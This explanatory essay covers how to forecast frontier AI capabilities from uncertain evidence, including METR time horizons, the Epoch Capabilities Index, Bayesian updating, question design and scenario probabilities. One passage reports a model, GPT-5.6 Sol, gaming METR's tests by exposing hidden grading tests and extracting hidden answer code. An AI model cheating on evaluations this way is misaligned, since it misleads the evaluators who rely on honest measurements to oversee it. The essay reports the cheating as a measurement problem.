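# How to reason about the future capabilities of frontier AI when the facts are uncertain

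## What forecasters are trying to predict and what evidence they have

Forecasting the capabilities of frontier AI means estimating what the most capable AI systems will be able to do at a later date, and how probable each outcome is. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Most come from a few companies, which people in the field call laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forecasters want to know the capability trajectory, which is how the abilities of the best models change over time. Their evidence is incomplete. Much of it comes from the laboratories' own reports, and some of the most informative evidence is secret.

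In the autumn of 2026 well-informed people looked at the same public record and disagreed about whether progress was speeding up. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the pace of AI since roughly that summer as his first reason for wanting the industry to slow down. The same month the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that the loop in which AI helps to build better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger merely to sustain itself. He also saw no acceleration yet in the rate of progress, according to the summary of his case in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

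In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds the opposing view, conceded part of this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems). He agreed that the public models alone fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the rate otherwise unchanged. But he thought a single jump no longer fit once he added the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. So at least part of the disagreement was about which models to count.

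### Who forecasts, and for whom

Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models) gather measurements and extend the trends. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts. Metaculus and Manifold pool predictions from large numbers of volunteers online. Laboratories forecast the performance of their own next models, mostly in private. Journalists and newsletter writers write about all of this for the general public.

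*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and its authors checked, lists officials setting policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research among the users of such forecasts. Their needs differ. People guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks have to consider a capability as soon as it exists, even if only inside one company, while a ministry that retrains workers can wait for effects in the labour market. The report also proposes triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

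Forecasts are often only loosely connected to decisions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere cites a Metaculus tournament that included a question on how many papers about language processing would appear online by 2030. It is hard to think of anyone whose decisions would depend on the answer.

### Three ways to measure a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted psychological tests of ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on them. Such scores are easy to understand but don't stay useful for long. Models soon reach the top of a test, often within two years of its release, and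 their scores then no longer distinguish them. The questions have also appeared in some models' training data. And forecasters can't join scores from different tests into a long trend, because 57% on one test isn't comparable to 57% on another.

METR devised the time horizon to get round this. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR pooled three sets of tasks. One set has 66 fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR established how long each task takes human experts, ran the models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model's success rate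 falls to 50%. Because difficulty is measured in human working time, weak old models and strong new ones can be plotted on the same chart.

METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much a time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. On the task suite METR used at the time, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures measure how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model can keep working.

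The third measure, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, using the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore ranks high even if it was never tested on the easy ones. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at 158.2, with a range from 155.4 to 165.8.

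A point on the index has no natural meaning, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points above GPT-5, so by that rule its time horizon should be about three times as long. The rule only converts one set of test results into another, so it doesn't show how the two models compare on work outside the tests.

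### Three gaps in the evidence

In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its models finished real research tasks inside the company. Naam notes that the models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that their horizon at 80% success was roughly 15 minutes. He had expected about four hours, 16 times as long, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, based on its index score and the five-point rule. His November paper, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds Google and gives horizons of about nine minutes there and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculated that benchmark-based estimates for OpenAI were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work.

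Part of the gap between test scores and useful work arises because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark, so they leave out messy ones. METR also takes its human times from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If that factor applied in full, it would leave a factor of about three unexplained out of Naam's 33. He concedes that he is not comparing like with like. Still, anyone who treats a test score as a measure of useful work will expect too much of current models. Even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings, so it would delay a forecast date only briefly if the horizon at work keeps doubling as fast as the one on the benchmark. Naam thinks it does not, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

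What a laboratory announces can also differ from what outsiders have verified. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew in part on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

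Company announcements can understate AI progress as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. A company has reasons to prefer a high number at a product launch and a modest one in a document about danger. A reader who treats an announcement as a measurement will therefore be more confident than the evidence allows. Outside review does not always make the evidence public either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

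Some models are not available to outsiders. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three such models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Epoch AI's public table has a row for an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, but no score for it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of research because most of it happens inside the laboratories.

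Outsiders see only released models, so they underestimate how capable the most advanced models are. Infrequent releases can also make a laboratory's steady progress look like a series of jumps.

An outsider may therefore overestimate what today's models do at work and underestimate how advanced the existing models are. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Putting numbers on a belief

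Forecasters use probabilities to handle this kind of evidence, and they treat a probability as a degree of belief. If someone is 90% sure they locked the front door, the 90% describes how strongly they believe it, not a property of the door. That number should change when they get new information.

Forecasters can sensibly begin with the base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. Before judging a friend's new company on its merits, for instance, a forecaster would look up how many new companies survive. Sempere suggests several base rates for this case (all start-ups, all new businesses, businesses founded by one's acquaintances). These will differ, so choosing which one to use already requires judgement.

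Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for moving from the starting belief to a new one. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Suppose an office worker puts the odds of rain at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and then sees a colleague walk in with a wet umbrella. If that is 12 times as probable when it is raining as when it is dry, the odds of rain become 12 to 4, a probability of 75%.

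How far a result should change a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, and selection effects are the most common reason for getting that ratio wrong. These arise when a result's publication depends on what it shows. Suppose a model with some skill passes a test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time by luck. A laboratory promises to publish the result whatever happens, runs the test once, and reports a pass. The likelihood ratio is 9, so prior odds of 1 to 4 that the model has the skill rise to 9 to 4, or from 20% to 69%. Now suppose the laboratory instead runs the test 20 times, independently, and reports only that the model passed, perhaps in the same words. A model with the skill would almost certainly pass at least once, but a model without it would have an 88% chance of doing so. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, and the probability that the model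 has the skill rises from 20% to 22%.

Forecasters are also a selected group. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who were already optimistic about AI may be the ones who become AI researchers. Sempere observes that his group of forecasters expected more technological change from AI than the group the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a study of existential risk, though the people in both groups had good track records.

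A good record here means calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Metaculus has been well calibrated on the questions that have resolved, which are mostly short-term. Calibration is much harder to establish for rare, large events. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until the catastrophe happens, which takes about fifty years on average, a forecaster who correctly says 2% every January will look slightly worse than one who says zero. Nobody has a calibration record on the arrival of human-level AI, because it would be the first event of its kind.

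Bayes' rule can only shift belief among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and Sempere suspects that with AI the true hypothesis is often not among them. His example is the rise of large language models, which observers who had thought about AI for years failed to foresee.

### Missing facts and unclear words

More data would reduce some disagreements but not others. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. They disagreed widely even though the question's meaning is fairly clear. In September 2026 Naam reported OpenAI's claim of an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. If mathematicians accept such a proof, it will settle the experts' disagreement.

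Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive depend partly on how it is defined. AGI loosely means an AI that can do most human work, but Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, had a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Much of that 69-year gap comes from the wording. The RAND report itself defines "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as systems that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar.

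Even a precisely defined capability has several dates: when a system first has it, when people use it widely, and when its effect appears in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The word "timelines" is imprecise for the same reason. The milestones in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* include an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can do every digital task.

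One way to clarify a dispute is to ask each side what it expects to observe. If the answers match, the two sides disagree only about words. The RAND report warns that clear definitions will not settle every dispute, because people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

The argument of autumn 2026 has something of each kind in it. Anthropic measures its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, so a speed-up on that scale is evidence about only one company. Naam accepts that Anthropic's public models have improved faster, but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. Both sides could therefore be right if Anthropic sped up while the frontier as a whole kept its old pace. Scores for every laboratory's unreleased models would settle whether the frontier has sped up, but not what caused Anthropic's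 acceleration. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

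## Defining the question and setting a baseline from measured trends

The question "How fast will AI improve?" is too vague for anyone to mark an answer right or wrong. To make it answerable, a forecaster has to specify a measure, a threshold on that measure, a date, and a rule for resolving disputes about the result. Forecasters often leave out the rule for disputes, and a result METR published in June 2026 shows how much can depend on it.

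Suppose two colleagues had bet in January on whether METR would measure a 50% time horizon above 24 hours for any public model by the end of June. On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around a model during a test. In one task its interim submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

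METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which puts the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), and leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Someone who bet that the horizon would be below 24 hours would win under the first method and lose under the other two, and the bet's wording doesn't specify which to use. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

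A clause that counts cheating as failure would have helped, but the colleagues would also have needed to agree on what happens when METR won't vouch for its own figure. Cancelling the bet isn't quite fair, because the strongest models are the most likely to make the test unreliable. If every such bet is void, the forecaster's record will consist mostly of bets on weaker models.

A more precise version might read: "By 31 December 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for a model the public can use, on the task suite METR then treats as current, counting cheating as failure. If METR calls the figure unreliable, the lower end of its 95% interval will be used instead." Specifying the task suite also matters, because revising the tasks can change the estimate for the same model. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from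 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, which would have changed the outcome of a bet on a five-hour horizon.

### How much of the spread is definition

Forecasts of general AI show the same problem on a larger scale. Metaculus runs two well-known questions about when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce such a system, so a model that a laboratory hasn't announced doesn't count.

For the "weakly general" question, a single system must do four things. It must convince judges that it is human in a Turing test of the kind once used in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must outscore three quarters of candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. And it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

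The criteria for the "general" question are stricter. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can use images and sound as well as text. It also has to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, average 90% on a broad set of academic exams, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

In late July 2026 the Metaculus forecast stood at August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strong one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI much later, at 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

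The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%, although medians don't multiply exactly). The year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is some way after 2050. The 2050 date and Metaculus's 2032 are different quantities, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

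On Metaculus, changing the definition moves the date by about four years, from 2028 to 2032. Using the same definition as each other, the institute's experts said 2050 and its superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Metaculus's 2032 and the institute's 2050 come from different people using different definitions.

Most of that 18-year gap probably comes from the definition, since two quite different groups gave forecasts only three years apart when they used the same one. This isn't proof, because Metaculus volunteers may simply expect faster progress than either group. The clean test would be to have the institute's panel answer Metaculus's question.

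Each definition has a requirement the other lacks. Metaculus requires robotic dexterity, which the institute leaves out. The institute's definition covers "every" occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years after a system had met the Metaculus criteria. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and someone has to put one system through all four tests, so the date for the weak Metaculus question depends partly on whether anyone chooses to do so.

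All these dates are older than the METR report on Anthropic from November, after which, thezvi writes, many people moved towards shorter timelines.

### From test results to a doubling time

Time horizons are easier to extrapolate than dates for AGI because METR has measured them in much the same way for years. The method has two stages. In the first, as METR (2026) set out in a March post on its modelling assumptions, it fits each model's passes and failures with a curve that can be written as

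p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5's original time horizons, 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model has about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The two horizons are far apart because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

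In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same factor over equal periods, so a single number, the doubling time, describes the trend. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because the data show no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

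Because the scale is logarithmic, overestimating every horizon by the same factor would make the whole line too high but leave its slope correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far this holds by carrying the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

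The choice of window, the period from which the forecaster takes the data, greatly changes the slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new fits on its enlarged task suite, with doubling times of 196 days over the full record since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

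A short window shows a real change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, and METR gave no confidence interval for the 89-day figure. Choosing the window after seeing the chart also introduces selection bias. Any noisy series has a stretch where it climbs unusually fast, and a forecaster who starts the window there will find an acceleration whether or not one happened.

### A year ahead from Claude Opus 4.6

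The arithmetic of a baseline is short. A model that Anthropic released in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or about 12 hours. If D is the doubling time in days, the expected horizon of the best model d days later is

12 hours × 2^(d/D)

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
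| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours | January 2027 |

The last column uses 167 hours because that is about a month of full-time work. The forecasts for February 2027 are roughly one, two and five working weeks.

The choice of window affects the forecast more than the statistical error METR reports. For models since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days around its estimate of 131 days. With the same formula, those limits give forecasts of 128 and 58 hours, a ratio of a little over two to one. The forecasts from the three windows differ by nearly five to one, so a forecaster who quotes only METR's interval leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

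The starting point is uncertain too. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks from its suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. With the lower starting point, the three forecasts become 26, 50 and 123 hours. The forecast dates are less sensitive to the starting point than the hours are. A 40% reduction is about three quarters of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling, every later milestone arrives a little over three months later.

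In March 2026, after publishing the three doubling times, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure. A penalty had made the success curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, but the doubling times don't. They should change little, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and the window since 2024 covers seven or eight. Even if the whole cut fell on the latest model, the 89-day doubling time would rise to roughly 93 days.

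GPT-5.6 Sol, about 140 days later, should have been an early check on these forecasts. The three doubling times predict about 20, 25 and 36 hours for the best model by then. METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours, which is below all three predictions, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours contains them all, so the result doesn't rule any of them out.

### When the test runs out

METR's suite had about 230 tasks, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that need at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the length of the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so the lengths of the longest tasks are quite uncertain. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. All three forecasts for February 2027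 are well above that, so nobody could have checked them on the suite that produced the trend.

Near the ceiling, even results on trivial tasks can distort the figure. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. With hardly any very long tasks to constrain the other end, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. In January, METR (2026) had already published a caution from one of the original paper's main authors, who thought that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

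Adding harder tasks would help, but it also changes the measure. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because old models' horizons fell while new models' rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Part of the faster trend therefore comes from the revision rather than from new models.

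METR revised its tests again in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast made before November should name the test suite it refers to, because time horizons measured on the new tasks don't continue the old trend line.

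The straight line also assumes that every tenfold increase in task length is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without that assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

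Frontier models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which would have made progress in those years look faster than it was. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the fast progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past it at 60 minutes, and nine months later Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 113 days, and both models were on the part of the scale where Fithian finds the straight line roughly right. An estimate from two models is crude, but this one is much closer to the doubling times from the recent windows than to the 196 days from the full record.

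### When the pace itself changes

A trend can also fail because the world has changed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives an example in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It had estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised that to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend too. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. People who planned their computer defences around the first estimate would have been badly behind within a year.

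When new results are above the trend line, a forecaster can't tell at first whether the growth rate has risen or one model has jumped ahead while the rate stayed the same. If a model is twice as good as the trend predicted and growth then continues as before, every later milestone arrives one doubling time early. If the doubling time has instead fallen from 131 days to 89, the wait for each further doubling is about a third shorter, and the error in the old forecast keeps growing. Only results from later models can show which has happened, so the sensible response to a single surprising result is to move the starting point up and give some weight to a steeper slope.

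The Epoch Capabilities Index is a steadier guide than any single test because a few odd tasks can't move it far. The Russian technology site iXBT reports two growth rates for the index in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration because it is modest and the two figures cover different periods and perhaps different models.

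By the five-point rule of thumb, a rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 130 days, and a rise of 16.4 points means it doubles every 111. The 130-day figure almost exactly matches METR's for models since 2023. This match is less impressive than it looks, because Naam describes the rule as an observation about the models in METR's own sample, at 80% success rather than 50%. Still, the index could have kept rising at a different rate, such as one that matched the fastest window instead of the middle one.

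The choice of reliability threshold can matter as much as the choice of index. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success on its own tasks, but the two trends seem to have diverged inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to those four percentages puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same fit, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

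Four percentages are too few for a precise fit, and OpenAI's researchers may have delegated different kinds of task as the models improved. But the fit suggests how OpenAI can report a doubling of success while Naam, who looks at the 80% level, sees hardly any growth. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam's trend is the relevant one for an employer who needs work done right four times out of five, while the 50% trend is relevant to someone worried about what an agent might achieve in half its attempts.

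### Will the line hold?

The best argument for trusting a long trend is that it has already continued through changes in method and despite foreseeable obstacles. METR's record since 2019 runs from models that could barely write a paragraph to models that complete a day's programming. Over those years, the laboratories changed their training methods more than once, and at almost any point an informed observer could have named an obstacle to further progress. A forecaster can extend the trend without knowing which method will produce the next doubling, as long as they know that well-funded people are looking for one.

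Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

People who expect a slowdown point out that progress has depended on rapidly growing amounts of computing power, electricity, data and money, none of which can outgrow the economy for ever. If a laboratory triples its spending on training every year, a budget of $1 billion becomes $243 billion in five years. Well before then, it would have to persuade investors that the returns justified the next tripling, and find power stations and chip factories, which take years to build. In the economic analysis that Naam cites, spending and other inputs explain much of the recent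 acceleration. This makes the worry more pressing, because growth that came from spending will slow when spending does.

OpenAI's figures include a growth rate that cannot last. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. If usage kept growing at that rate each month, it would pass $780,000 a day within a year.

Some of the recent speed may also have come from a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. A laboratory that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, by raising the share to half. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. On this view, the 89-day doubling time reflects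 the shift, and the trend should fall back towards its older pace afterwards. However, the argument doesn't establish when growth will slow, and laboratories may find another cheap source of gains in the meantime, including AI that does research.

For a forecast one year ahead, the trend since 2023 seems the best starting point. The trend over the full record has already proved too slow. According to METR's January post, growth in the nine months after the original paper was about sixfold, while a seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of 2.4. The trend since 2024 is based on the fewest models and is the most easily distorted by a one-time gain. The baseline for February 2027 would therefore be about 80 hours on tasks like those in METR's January suite, with 44 and 206 hours as plausible alternatives rather than limits.

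The further out the forecast, the more weight the slowdown arguments deserve relative to the trend line. Three years from February 2026, the same doubling times give task lengths of about 580, 3,900 and 61,000 hours. The first is a few months of work for one person. The last is about 30 years, and METR has no way to time somebody on a task that long.

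## Giving probabilities to competing scenarios

METR's doubling times lead to forecasts that differ a hundredfold after three years, and studying the chart more closely won't narrow the gap. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a view about what would cause progress to slow down, hold its pace or speed up. A scenario describes a course of events built around such causes. Scenario planning tests a decision against several scenarios without ranking them, while scenario forecasting gives each one a probability. People often confuse the two and read a planning document as a prediction.

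### Planning or forecasting

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They decline to assign probabilities to these futures. The nine technical experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also assigns no probabilities to its five scenarios, which are meant to help officials find a course of action that works under a range of conditions.

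Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI similarly. A probability can also be of limited use, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, adds that when growth compounds, a median forecast may be a poor guide to what to prepare for.

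How planners should spend their budgets depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a city could spend $10 million now on a retraining service that would save it $30 million if AI progress speeds up and nothing otherwise. The service is worth buying only if the chance of a speed-up is above one in three. The city can't decide whether to buy it without estimating that chance, however much it discusses the fast scenario.

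Leaving out the probabilities isn't neutral either, because readers supply their own. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. A reader who gives the five scenarios equal weight can't also give the three trajectories equal weight, because each trajectory's probability then depends on how many scenarios the report happens to include in it.

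Scenario planning is the right tool when an action requires few resources and helps in most futures, or when a department wants to find out what it has failed to consider. If an action helps in only one future, deciding whether to take it requires a forecast of how likely that future is. An official who wants to know whether she can change an outcome needs to estimate its probability both if she acts and if she doesn't.

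### The main rivals

Official documents give largely the same range of scenarios. According to the law firm Wiggin, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats three paths as plausible by 2030: a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at current rates, and dramatic acceleration. A fourth position concerns AI's effects on society rather than how fast it improves.

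**Slowing or plateau.** Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts deep learning more broadly. In a particularly strong version of this view, current systems fall short of general intelligence and also can't invent the methods needed to reach it, so progress has to wait for people to have the ideas.

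Progress may also slow for practical reasons. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Hobbs and colleagues add that power supply may start to limit the growth of training runs around 2030, and that the gains from reinforcement learning may not carry over to work that can't be graded automatically.

If this is right, we should expect the laboratories to keep buying more computing power but gain less from it. Models should keep improving on familiar tests while still failing at problems unlike those they trained on. Sarma and colleagues would look for this pattern in the first training runs costing $10 billion or more.

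The probability of a plateau depends on when it is supposed to start. Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, and in their scenario where progress stalls, the models of 2030 do tasks that take a person hours. That scenario is already hard to defend, because the AI work from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list includes a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A plateau starting in 2027 is still possible.

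The case for **steady progress** is based mostly on past growth, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three rates. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how well developers use it.

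Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute may produce less than tenfold growth in ability. If each equal step in ability needs ten times the effective compute of the step before, ability rises by one step a year, which is steady but unspectacular. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which applies. Someone who believes in steady progress expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to keep rising at about its present rate, and expects the growing difficulty of research to roughly cancel out any help that AI gives to researchers.

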